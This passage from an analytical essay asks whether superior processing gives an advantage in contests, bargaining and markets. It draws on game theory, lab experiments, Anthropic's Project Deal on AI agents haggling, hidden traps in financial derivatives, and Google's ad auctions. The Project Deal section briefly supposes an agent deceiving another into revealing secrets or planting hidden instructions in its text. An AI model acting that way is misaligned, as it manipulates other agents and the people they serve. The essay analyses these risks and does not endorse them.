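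The copies would still have to deal with human customers, courts and governments, and they would tend to make the same mistakes as one another. An owner's computing power limits how many copies it can run, and a rival with a similar system can run copies too. If two firms had equally good AI, the advantage would come from owning more computers.

### Benefits that go to other people

Patel also borrows a comparison from the economist Garett Jones, who wrote *Hive Mind* (2015). Within a country, each extra IQ point goes with roughly 1 per cent higher pay, while between countries, each extra point in the average score goes with roughly 6 per cent higher income per person. Ten extra points would therefore correspond to about 10 per cent more income for an individual but about 80 per cent more income per person for a country (1.06^10 ≈ 1.8).

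Jones thinks the difference exists because much of the benefit of a person's intelligence goes to others. People with higher scores tend to save more, which gives their neighbours more capital. They also seem to cooperate more. Jones collected decades of experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma at American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their university's average entrance-test score. Some products also need a team of careful people, because one mistake can ruin everyone's work. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him.

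The national figures are far less reliable than the Swedish registers. Many come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who used small, unrepresentative samples for some poor countries and filled gaps with the scores of neighbouring ones. They put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and put it at about 82. Countries that score higher on international school tests, which have much better samples, also tend to be richer.

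Even perfect scores wouldn't show what causes the link between test results and national wealth. Rich countries can afford better food, schools and health care, which can raise scores, just as iodine does. Terviö notes that Finnish conscripts' scores kept rising from one generation to the next, too quickly for genetic change to be a likely cause. Good government could also make a country both richer and better educated. Comparisons within one country largely avoid this problem, because everyone lives under the same laws. Some of the gap between 1 and 6 per cent is therefore probably not a benefit of intelligence.

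Jones and the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly apply the idea to enhancement in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects* (2020). They argue that a person's prosperity depends heavily on the traits of the people around them, so parents who choose a more intelligent child also benefit everyone the child later works and trades with. If intelligence were mainly a positional good, it would raise individual incomes more than national ones.

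If they are even partly right, an enhanced person would keep only some of the value of being enhanced, which weakens premise 2 for individuals. But it makes the premise more plausible for groups, because a firm or state could keep many of the benefits that its employees or citizens bring one another. Such a group might pull ahead of its rivals even if its cleverest members got very little for themselves, as Trevithick did.

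## What the smarter side gains in a contest or a deal

Careers depend on family, charm and luck as well as intelligence, so the Swedish records show little about what happens when a smarter person competes or bargains directly with a less smart one. Game theorists can work out what players of unequal ability could achieve in a given game, and experimenters can observe what such players do achieve.

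### Guessing the other side's next move

In matching pennies, one of the simplest contests, two players each choose heads or tails and put down their coins at the same moment. The first player wins a pound from the second if the coins match and loses a pound to the second if they differ. A player who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability will break even on average, whatever the other does. Neither player can guarantee a better average than that, so the value of the game, which is the average result when both play as well as possible, is zero.

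In a single round, a genius has no advantage over someone who chooses by tossing the coin. Over many rounds, a player who falls into a pattern will lose to one who spots it. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) works out how much more capable the stronger player has to be to gain from this. The players are finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state has a move and a rule that picks the next state according to what the opponent just did. A machine with two states can alternate heads and tails, and one with a thousand can repeat a list of a thousand moves.

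Suppose that the weaker player has n states and the stronger has Q(n). Ben-Porath proved that the stronger player gains nothing in the limit if

ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows.

Any power of n meets this condition, so a player with n² states, or even n¹⁰⁰, does no better in the long run than one with n.

The weaker player can protect itself by tossing a coin n times before the game, storing the results in its n states and repeating them forever. Each time the list restarts, the stronger machine is in one of its Q(n) states, and each state amounts to a fixed plan for the next n rounds. Any one plan will win about half its rounds against coin tosses. With a list of 1,000 tosses, the chance that a particular plan wins 600 or more rounds is less than one in a billion. If the stronger machine has a million states, the chance that at least one of its plans does that well is still less than one in a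 thousand.

The list repeats, so the stronger player could win every round if it remembered the whole list. But a finite automaton's only memory is its current state, so it needs a different state for each list it might have to remember. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so this takes about 2ⁿ states.

Ben-Porath's other theorem covers an even larger advantage. If Q(n) is of the order of exp(c n ln n), for a large enough constant c, the stronger player can hold the weaker one down to the best result it can guarantee itself without randomising. In matching pennies, the weaker player then loses every round after some point.

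The stronger machine does this by guessing and checking. Its designer lists every possible n-state opponent. The machine plays the perfect reply to the first one on the list until it loses a round, which rules that opponent out. It then moves to the next opponent on the list that fits the game so far. Eventually it reaches the right one and never loses again.

If every machine starts in its first state, the list contains 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ machines. Each of the n states has one of two moves, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, and a next state for each of the opponent's two possible moves, which gives n²ⁿ combinations. Playing against each candidate takes up to n states, so n × 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ states are enough to beat them all.

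| States of the weaker player | Possible machines | States that are enough to beat them all | Memory needed to hold that many states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 64 | 128 | 7 bits |
| 3 | 5,832 | 17,496 | 15 bits |
| 5 | 312,500,000 | 1,562,500,000 | 31 bits |

Ben-Porath's own figures are n times larger because they count each choice of starting state separately, but renumbering the states makes that unnecessary.

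These sizes are sufficient but not proven to be the minimum. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, found a much smaller design for this game. It is smaller because the stronger machine doesn't have to account for what its opponent would do after winning a round, since it is built to stop the opponent from winning any. For 20-state opponents, guessing and checking takes about 2 × 10⁵⁹ states, while Makarov's design takes fewer than 2 × 10¹³. Makarov also proved that when n is large, no design works with many fewer than 2ⁿ states.

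An exponential advantage takes little memory, as the last column of the table shows. Ten bits can be in 1,024 states, and 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A cheap phone could store the weaker player's list of 1,000 tosses and win every round from then on. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, proves that an efficient computer program can learn to beat any finite automaton at matching pennies, and that the number of rounds this takes grows only as a power of the automaton's size. The theorem about small advantages therefore protects the weaker side less than it first appears to.

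The weaker side has a much better defence, which is to toss a new coin in every round. That takes a single state, and no opponent of any size can beat it. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, calls the theory of two-player zero-sum games trivial once the machines can randomise as they play. (In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss.)

A footballer taking a penalty is in a similar position, because the goalkeeper usually has to dive before seeing where the ball is going. A goalkeeper who has studied the striker's past penalties can exploit a habit of shooting left, but gains little if the striker picks a side by tossing a coin.

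A short game also protects the weaker side. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, report that an unlimited player can get its full advantage over an n-state machine if the game lasts for many more than n ln n rounds, which is about 7,000 for a machine with 1,000 states. Few businesses negotiate with the same partner that many times, and Neyman conjectured that the unlimited player gains nothing in a game much shorter than n ln n rounds.

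### Chess, Go and the cost of finding a good strategy

These results don't protect a weak chess player, whose problem is finding a good strategy. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing one, and deals only with the first. The players in the theorems can consider every strategy up to their size limit, and in matching pennies the safe strategy is obvious anyway.

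Chess has a best strategy too, in the sense that perfect play would guarantee each side some result. But nobody has found it, because there are too many positions to check. Choosing moves at random doesn't help, since the opponent sees each move before replying and most random moves are bad. Both players have to find good moves by thinking, and the one who finds better moves usually wins. The same is true of Go. Computers overtook the best humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in 2016. Even champions now have almost no chance against them in either game.

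In easier games, people can reach the point where more ability no longer helps. In Hit 15, two players take turns adding one, two or three points to a running total, and whoever reaches 15 wins. A player who leaves the total at 3, 7 or 11 can force a win. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cite an experiment in which more intelligent people played closer to this strategy. Once both players know the strategy, though, whoever goes first wins.

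How much intelligence is worth in a contest therefore depends partly on how hard it is for the weaker side to find a safe strategy. The second bidder for the haulage company could have avoided any loss by not bidding, but the first firm would then have bought the company cheaply. Outside board games, people can often protect themselves from a cleverer partner by walking away, but they then lose whatever they would have gained from the deal.

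### When it pays to be simple

Most deals offer something to both sides, and in those deals the simpler player sometimes benefits from being simple. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied repeated games between a finite automaton and an opponent with unlimited abilities. They considered only automata that can return from any state to any other, so that no early mistake by the opponent is permanent. They proved that the unlimited player has a strategy that is best against every such automaton. Roughly, it works out which automaton it is facing and then plays the best reply. But this makes its behaviour predictable, and in some games the weaker player can use that predictability to "blackmail" the stronger one.

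The prisoner's dilemma can show how. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose the simple player is a machine that cooperates in one round, defects in the next, and repeats this pattern as long as its opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, the machine defects until the opponent has cooperated twice in a row, then starts the pattern again.

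An opponent who understands the machine perfectly can't do better than to cooperate every time. The opponent then scores 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. The machine averages 3.5, more than twice as much, and needs just three states to do it. Defecting whenever the machine cooperates would bring the opponent 4 points followed by two rounds with nothing, an average of 1.33, and defecting every time would bring an average of 1.

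Blackmail works only if the simple player is committed and the clever one knows it. In a shop with fixed prices, for example, the assistant at the till has no authority to give discounts, so a brilliant haggler pays the same as everyone else. Blackmail is impossible in a zero-sum game, because the simple player cannot hurt its opponent without helping itself. Gilboa and Samet proved that in such games the unlimited player can push any finite automaton down to the best result the automaton could guarantee itself.

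Finding out what the other side will do can also be slow and risky. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that works like a combination lock. It defects until its opponent plays one particular sequence of moves, then starts to cooperate. With a sequence of 20 moves, the machine needs 21 states, but an opponent who doesn't know the sequence could need a million rounds to find it. Other machines are "vengeful" and punish a single early move forever, so a clever player could ruin its chances by experimenting.

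The more knowledgeable side can use commitment to its advantage. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) identified a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some of them extortionate, that fix a relation between the two players' scores whatever the opponent does.

With the points above, an extortion strategy is easy to write down. Cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. Suppose that the extorter cooperates with a 60 per cent chance if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. If the other player cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the extorter cooperates in 0.6y of them, and the long-run averages are

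extorter = 1 + 3y − 0.6y = 1 + 2.4y

other player = 1 − y + 3 × 0.6y = 1 + 0.8y

Both players would get 1 point if neither ever cooperated. The extorter's gain above 1 point is three times the other player's. The other player still does best by always cooperating, which earns them 1.8 points and the extorter 3.4.

A better memory would not help the victim, because these formulas depend only on y and remembering the whole game can't change them. Press and Dyson proved more generally that against an opponent who reacts only to the previous round, a player gains nothing from remembering further back. The extorter's advantage comes from knowing the mathematics, and anyone can follow the rule once they have read it.

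Press and Dyson's extorter does best against what they call an evolutionary player, which keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own score. A player who understands the extortion can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. Both then get 1 point a round. The extorter loses 2.4 points a round and the other player only 0.8, so the refusal could be a strong threat. If both players use the extortion rule, each returns only 60 per cent of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and both end up with 1 point a round.

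For the same reason, a strategy that beats each partner individually can do badly in a large population. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that extorters do very well in head-to-head contests but poorly in large populations where successful strategies spread. More generous strategies, which cooperate and forgive defection, replace them. A merchant with many possible customers is more like a member of such a population than a player in a two-person game. But when a factory needs a part that only one supplier sells, their dealings are much closer to the two-person game.

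### Clever people in laboratory games

Real people are neither finite automata nor unlimited minds. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, measured people's intelligence and then had them play repeated games within groups of similar ability. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore gained a player only 2 points in that round, and if the partner then stopped cooperating, the player would earn 23 fewer points in each later round.

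Proto and colleagues found that more and less intelligent groups began by cooperating at similar rates, but cooperation then became almost universal in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others. Conscientiousness and agreeableness also made a difference at first, but their effect faded.

The effect of intelligence was strong in games where cheating brought an immediate gain but a larger loss later. Proto and colleagues suspected that the less intelligent players often understood a good strategy but failed to stick to it. Psychologists have found a similar problem in much simpler tasks, where people can repeat an instruction correctly and still forget to follow it.

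The intelligent groups in the experiment did better because they made more money together, without anyone having to lose. This is evidence against the idea that clever people will mainly use their ability to take more from others, and it fits Jones's finding that students cooperated more at universities with higher entrance scores. But the clever people in the experiment played with other clever people, so it doesn't show how they would treat a weaker partner.

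Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos later compared groups separated by intelligence with mixed groups in *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*. Cooperation was higher in the mixed groups, so playing with less able partners didn't lead the more able players to cheat all the time. In everyday life, though, people often have some idea of how clever the other person is, and that may change how they behave.

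Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players how intelligent their partners were. In the prisoner's dilemma this reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less able. The researchers also tested the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to agree but each prefers a different agreement, like a couple choosing between two films. When the two agreements paid fairly similar amounts, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred one, and the pair often failed to agree. When the difference was larger, the more intelligent players gave way.

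The last result is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts. The more intelligent players conceded in the games where getting their own way was worth most. They may have seen that a stalemate would be worse for them than a bad agreement, much as Gilboa and Samet's unlimited player gives in to a machine that doesn't yield. In the games with less at stake, they did push for more, but instead of winning a larger share they mostly missed agreements, which is bad for both players.

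The players in these experiments were also fairly close in ability. Proto and colleagues chose games they thought a typical college student could easily work out. That leaves little room for the kind of advantage a chess champion has over a beginner, or that one AI system might have over another.

### Bargaining between unequal AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents of different quality bargained over real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person got a budget of $100. The agents then posted ads, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system, and the humans couldn't step in once trading began.

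Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants learned which it was after filling in a survey about all four. They then exchanged the goods traded in that market, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

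In the mixed markets, which tested unequal bargaining, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

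The effects come to 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, $20.05. Anthropic points out that the median price was only $12, which makes the effects look like a fifth of the price or more, but they are averages, so the average price is a fairer comparison. Each person made between five and six deals, counting both purchases and sales, so the better model was worth about $14 per person in prices over the whole market. Some of this may not come from haggling, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding people who wanted what it was selling.

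The price advantage depended almost entirely on having a better model than the other side. If buyer and seller both had Opus, their advantages would nearly cancel, leaving the seller about 23 cents better off. But the extra deals, which would not otherwise have happened, can benefit both sides.

The participants didn't seem to notice which model they had. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Satisfaction with individual deals was slightly higher for Opus, but the difference could easily have been chance. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might lose out in real markets without realising it.

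The evidence on how people felt about their deals is weaker than the price results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their set of deals from Opus and 11 preferred the set from Haiku. With so few people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. People also ended up with different things in each market, and someone might reasonably prefer a snowboard they loved from one market to a slightly cheaper set of books from the other.

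Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. Their items were no less likely to sell. These sellers may have asked for more because their items were more valuable, so the result doesn't show that a high asking price is worth more than a better model.

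Even the stronger model made mistakes that a human haggler would avoid. In the all-Opus market, an agent looking to buy a bike for a participant called Rowan advertised that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, and Rowan's agent bargained the price down to $65.

Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025 about how model size affects negotiation. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's demographic characteristics and the instructions they gave their agents affected the results. This conflicts with Project Deal, and it matters for premise 2 because, if instructions matter a lot, two firms with the same model could still do very differently, and the advantage would partly belong to whoever gave better instructions.

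Project Deal was also a friendly market. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and one told Claude that it was important to seem nice and not haggle. Ping-pong balls and old bikes are easy to judge, unlike complicated financial products, in which a seller may be able to hide bad assets from buyers with less computing power. Companies with more money at stake might train their agents to exploit weaker ones. Anthropic mentions that an agent could trick another into revealing information it should keep secret, or slip hidden instructions into the text the other agent reads. An agent that could reliably discover the most a buyer would pay might gain far more than 13 per cent.

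Even 13 per cent would be a large amount for a wholesaler with thousands of products, since many wholesalers make a profit of only a few per cent on sales. But a firm that kept losing that much would have a strong reason to get a better agent. Both models in the experiment were on sale to the public, so a Haiku user could have removed the disadvantage by paying for Opus. The advantage would be harder to remove if the stronger side had a model that nobody else could buy, or if the weaker side never found out it was losing.

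## How superior processing can make a market harder to see through

A seller can keep buyers uninformed by hiding a fact, as a used-car dealer does by not mentioning a failing gearbox. It can also publish everything in a form that buyers can't analyse, as happened to the second bidder for the haulage company.

More time would have helped the second bidder, but some published information would be too hard for any buyer to analyze. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 takes a minute with pencil and paper and gives 39,888,977. Someone who sees only the answer may have to try several hundred prime numbers to find the two factors. If the number had 1,000 digits, no known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in any plausible time.

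*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a contract that only its seller can price. The contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller made the number by multiplying the factors, so the seller knows them and can estimate the chance of a payout. A buyer who can't factor the number can't tell what the contract is worth, even after reading all of it.

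The seller needs no special ability to do this, since anyone who can multiply could write the contract. Arora and colleagues point out that even Goldman Sachs couldn't price it. This is a problem for premise 3. Dealings can be completely open and still impossible to see through, but the advantage goes to whoever sets the puzzle, who may be much less capable than the people who fail to solve it.

### Bad loans in plain view

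Nobody sells contracts like that one, so Arora and colleagues looked for the same effect in products that banks sell. They measured it by the lemon cost, the value lost in a trade because the buyer fears, or doesn't notice, that the seller is passing on bad goods. A plainer 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* explains this with used cars. If a working car is worth $1,000 and a fifth of the cars on sale are worthless, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. The owner of a good car will sell only if she values it at least $200 less than the buyer does, so the lemon cost is $200.

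Banks can reduce this cost with a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, which pools many loans and divides the repayments. Suppose a bank has 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing. It sells the right to the first $80 million of repayments, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest. The bank knows whether the expected default rate is 10 or 15 per cent, but the buyer doesn't. The difference is worth $5 million for the whole pool but only about $150,000 for the senior tranche if defaults are independent, because the buyer loses money only when more than 20 borrowers default. The buyer therefore has little reason to worry about what the bank knows.

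That protection can fail when a bank sells many such products at once, because the bank chooses which loans go into which product. For example, a bank might have 1,000 classes of 100 similar loans each, such as mortgages from one region to people with similar credit scores. In 900 classes, each loan has an even chance of default. In the other 100, every loan will default, and only the bank knows which classes these are. The bank makes 1,000 products, each containing 100 loans, all from different classes. A product pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing.

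With no bad loans, a product would have 50 defaults, give or take 5, and one product in a thousand would fail. If the seller spreads the bad loans evenly, each product gets ten of them and about 13 of the 1,000 products fail. But if it packs them into 200 products, with 50 in each, nearly all of the 200 fail. The seller keeps any repayments that it doesn't owe to the buyers, so it profits from the extra failures.

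The seller needs a smaller share of bad loans in a larger pool. Chance variation in the number of defaults grows only roughly with the square root of the pool's size, and the seller only has to add enough bad loans to exceed that variation. In a pool of 10,000 loans with an equally cautious limit of 5,150 defaults, 500 bad loans, or one in twenty, would make failure about 98 per cent likely. In the pool of 100, half the loans had to be bad.

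A buyer doesn't know which classes are bad but can see which classes supplied each product. If the seller mixed the loans at random, no large group of classes should keep appearing together in the same products. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group and refuse to buy if one looked suspicious. But with 1,000 classes, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ groups of 100, so no real buyer could check them all.

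Faster tests would catch the crude trap above. Two honestly mixed products share about ten classes, while two loaded ones share about 28, so a buyer could find the loaded products by comparing products in pairs. In a much larger market, a seller can spread the trap more thinly. Arora and colleagues review the fast methods they know of and identify a range of cases in which all of them fail. Computer scientists call the general task the hidden dense subgraph problem. If the classes and products are dots, with a line joining each product to the classes it draws on, a trap is a patch with too many lines. Many researchers believe that no fast method can find a thin enough patch, and some have proposed basing encryption on the problem.

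Making every trade public doesn't help the buyer in this model, who can already see them all. Prices can reveal some of what informed traders know, but here the seller offers all its products on the same terms, so there are no price differences to learn from. A regulator who looks at the same public records faces the same problem as the buyer.

Waiting to see which loans default reveals the bad classes only in some cases. If every loan in the bad classes defaults, those classes are easy to recognise afterwards. But suppose good classes have default rates from 20 to 80 per cent and bad ones from 50 to 80. Half of the good classes then look just like bad ones, and the trap seems hard to find even after the losses. Arora and colleagues prove a version of this only for a slightly different model. A regulator may also have the power to demand the seller's files, and an internal list of the bad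 classes would reveal the trap immediately.

### How much the trap is worth

The damage depends on the type of product. Arora and colleagues give formulas for the lemon cost that leave out constant factors, so they give only rough estimates. The table applies them to 10,000 classes and 1,000 products with 1,000 loans each. Costs are relative to that of selling the loans unpackaged, which is set to 1.

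| What the seller offers | Lemon cost if buyers can rule out a trap | Lemon cost if they can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans without packaging | 1 | 1 |
| Products that pay in full or not at all | 0.3 | 3 |
| Ordinary senior tranches | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With all-or-nothing products, the trap can cost buyers more than the bad loans do. With ordinary senior tranches, which lose value gradually, the trap makes the cost about ten times as high, but buyers are still much better off than if they had bought the loans directly. Arora and colleagues argue that real products often behave more like the all-or-nothing kind, because even a small loss can lead to a lower credit rating, lawsuits and a sudden fall in price. The danger is greatest in products built out of other products. In their model, an all-or-nothing product made from other all-or-nothing products is almost certain to pay if the seller mixed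 the loans honestly, and almost certain to pay nothing if the seller set a trap.

A seller profits from this only if its buyers are too trusting. Arora and colleagues also work out what happens when buyers know they can't check. In their example, the seller needs cash and values a dollar of future repayments at 90 cents today. A tenth of its loan classes are bad, as buyers expect on average. If it can't sell at all, it loses 9 per cent of what the portfolio would be worth with no bad loans. Selling the loans one by one reduces the loss to 6.2 per cent, and selling many products to buyers who can rule out a trap reduces it to 2.3 per cent. When buyers can't rule out a trap, they assume the worst and the seller loses 8.5 per cent, almost as much as if it had sold nothing. This seller would gain if buyers could check its products, but it has no simple way to prove that it is honest.

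Many buyers were too trusting before the financial crash of 2008. Rating agencies tested CDOs with simple simulations that were not designed to find traps. The best-known accusation of the period, however, involves ordinary concealment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let a hedge fund help choose the mortgages in a product called Abacus while the fund was betting against it. Two banks that bought Abacus without knowing this lost almost $1 billion within months, according to the plainer version of the paper. Goldman paid $550 million to settle without admitting or denying the allegations.

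Nobody has shown that a bank ever planted the kind of trap that Arora and colleagues describe. They say that historical data may not settle the question, since a good trap looks like bad luck and firms' derivative trades were never fully public. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on Princeton's CITP technology-policy blog, drew two good objections from a reader, Keith Irwin. He said that the paper never estimates how long the search would take for products of realistic size, and that a buyer might need only an approximate price. Barak, a co-author of the paper, replied that they had not studied real derivatives thoroughly, but that more complicated real products should be harder to analyse.

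Irwin's point about size is stronger than the one about approximation. The theory describes what happens as markets become very large, and in the market of 1,000 products a simple comparison of pairs was enough. Approximation is less promising because any estimate good enough to separate trapped products from honest ones would also solve the puzzle. This objection depends on the hidden dense subgraph problem being as hard as Arora and colleagues assume, and they accept that a better algorithm would reduce the damage.

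### Building products that can't hide a trap

Buyers don't need to search for traps if the product's design leaves no room for one. Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposes that sellers use a fixed layout specifying which positions supply which products. The seller can still put its bad assets in any positions. A buyer only has to check that the seller followed the layout, which is easy.

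The layout must be an expander, a network in which any small group of assets reaches almost as many different products as possible. Suppose a seller has 50 bad assets and puts each one into 100 products, making 5,000 placements. If the layout guarantees that any 50 assets reach at least 4,750 different products, at most 250 placements can be repeats, so at least 4,500 products contain exactly one bad asset. Zuckerman proves that in a case like this the seller could change the total value of any tranche by at most a tenth of what a simple bound would allow.

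Zuckerman also relaxes some of Arora and colleagues' assumptions. In his model, the same recession can hurt all the assets, and the bad ones don't have to be worthless. But he leaves products built from other products, which are the most vulnerable, as an open problem.

Almost any random layout is good, but it is hard to prove that a particular one is. Zuckerman can construct layouts with such a proof, but they work well only at enormous sizes. With a million assets, a million products and each asset in 100 products, his formula gives a useful guarantee against only one bad asset.

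A cheaper solution may be to keep the seller from controlling the mixing. Arora and colleagues suggest that a trusted public authority could supply the random numbers, and a reader of the Princeton blog proposed that buyer and seller generate them together. The seller would first have to commit to a numbered list of its assets. Otherwise, as Zuckerman warns about similar schemes, it could keep renaming them until the draw suited it. Honest sellers might adopt such a system voluntarily, because they have no other way to prove their honesty.

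### Hidden fees and awkward comparisons

Most confusing markets are much simpler than a hidden subgraph. In a 2006 paper on what they called shrouded attributes, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson studied firms that advertise a low price for a basic product and charge a lot for extras, such as printer ink or a hotel's minibar. Some customers don't think about the extras until it is too late. Gabaix and Laibson showed that an honest competitor may have no reason to expose the trick, even though economists might expect it to do so to win those customers.

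For example, suppose it costs a hotel £100 to provide a room. The hotel advertises the room at £80, and half of its guests spend another £40 on parking and breakfast, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. It takes £100 per guest on average and breaks even. An honest hotel charges £100 with everything included and runs an advertisement explaining its rival's trick. A guest who learns from it can now book the £80 room, park down the street and bring breakfast. If the expense and inconvenience amount to £5, the total is £85, which is less than the honest hotel's £100, so the advertisement has given the guest a reason to choose the rival.

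Confusion can therefore survive in a market with plenty of competition. But the first hotel makes no extra profit from it either, because competition has pushed down the price of the room. Inattentive guests pay £120 and attentive ones pay £85, so the inattentive guests subsidise the attentive ones. The hotel can profit from the confusion only if something else keeps competitors from cutting their room prices.

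A 2009 study by Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison found similar tricks among small online shops selling computer memory in the early 2000s. Customers compared prices on a site called Pricewatch, and a shop that raised the price of its cheapest memory by 1 per cent lost about 20 per cent of its sales. That should have left almost no profit, so the shops made comparison less useful. Some listed a memory module for $1 and added a $40 delivery charge at the checkout. Others offered a poor product at the top of the list, then used their own website to persuade visitors to buy a better one at a higher margin. Demand for the better products was much less sensitive to price.

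These were small shops with no remarkable analysts or software. Like the contract with the 1,000-digit number, they show that someone with little ability can confuse people with more. A seller with a processing advantage could probably do it better, for instance by testing thousands of versions of a price list to find the one customers misread most often. But competitors could copy that version as soon as it went online, unless it depended on data that only the first seller had.

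### Google's advertising auctions

Google did have such data in the market for online advertising. When someone opens a web page, computers auction the advertising space on it before the page finishes loading. The publisher, such as a newspaper, offers the space through a program called an ad server. Advertisers bid for it with buying tools, and an exchange runs the auction. Google owns a leading product at every stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool now called Google Ads. So in many auctions it acted for the seller, ran the sale and bid for the buyers.

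Google's ad exchange, AdX, had information that other bidders lacked. Under an arrangement called Last Look, AdX could see the best price from rival exchanges before its own bidders had to commit. If a rival had offered $3.00, AdX could win with $3.01, even if the rival would have gone to $5. Another arrangement, First Look, let AdX buy ad space before other exchanges could make live bids. Google ended Last Look in 2019 but introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its competitors.

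Google also used past bids in a secret program called Bernanke, launched in 2013, which a group of states led by Texas described in a lawsuit. AdX then ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two Google Ads customers bid $10 and $8, and the best outside bid is $6. Leaving fees aside, the winner should pay the publisher $8. According to the states, Google could drop the $8 bid from the auction, so that the publisher got $6, and still charge the winner $8. It pooled the $2 difference and used the money to raise its customers' bids in other auctions that they would have narrowly lost. Past bids helped Google work out how far to adjust each new bid.

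Neither the publisher nor the winning advertiser could have detected this alone, since each saw only one of the two prices. Google acknowledged that the program existed and that it had not told publishers the details. It denied doing anything improper and said that other buying tools held similar data.

The US Justice Department and 17 states brought a separate case, mainly about how Google tied its products together. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the worldwide markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* notes that she rejected a third claim, about advertisers' tools, and did not find that Google's purchases of the ad-technology firms DoubleClick and Admeld were anticompetitive on their own. Google argued that publishers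 have many alternatives and choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective.

The effect on prices was substantial but not enormous. AdX charged publishers 20 per cent of each sale. An expert for the plaintiffs estimated that removing the Unified Pricing Rules would by itself lower the fee to about 16.6 per cent, close to what rivals charged. A publisher would then keep about $34 more on every $1,000 of advertising.

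This is the best real example of premise 3, but superior processing explains only part of it. A rival with better software could not have copied Last Look without access to the bids. Google could see them because of its position in the market, which it had partly bought by acquiring DoubleClick in 2008. Bernanke fits the premise better because it used old records to improve bids, but it also relied on Google handling both the advertiser's money and the bid. Google's market power probably helped create the secrecy as much as it resulted from it.

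The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and to publish the code that picks the winning advertisement. Judge Brinkema refused both in a decision unsealed on 16 September 2026. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* reports her view that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" and that lack of trust alone could not justify one.

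She decided instead that Google must stop tying the products together, give up First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules in the sales the case covered, and send AdX's live bids to competing ad servers. Google (2025) had offered much of this in a court filing 16 months earlier, along with three years of outside monitoring. The rules are to last six years, and The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that the government had asked for 15.

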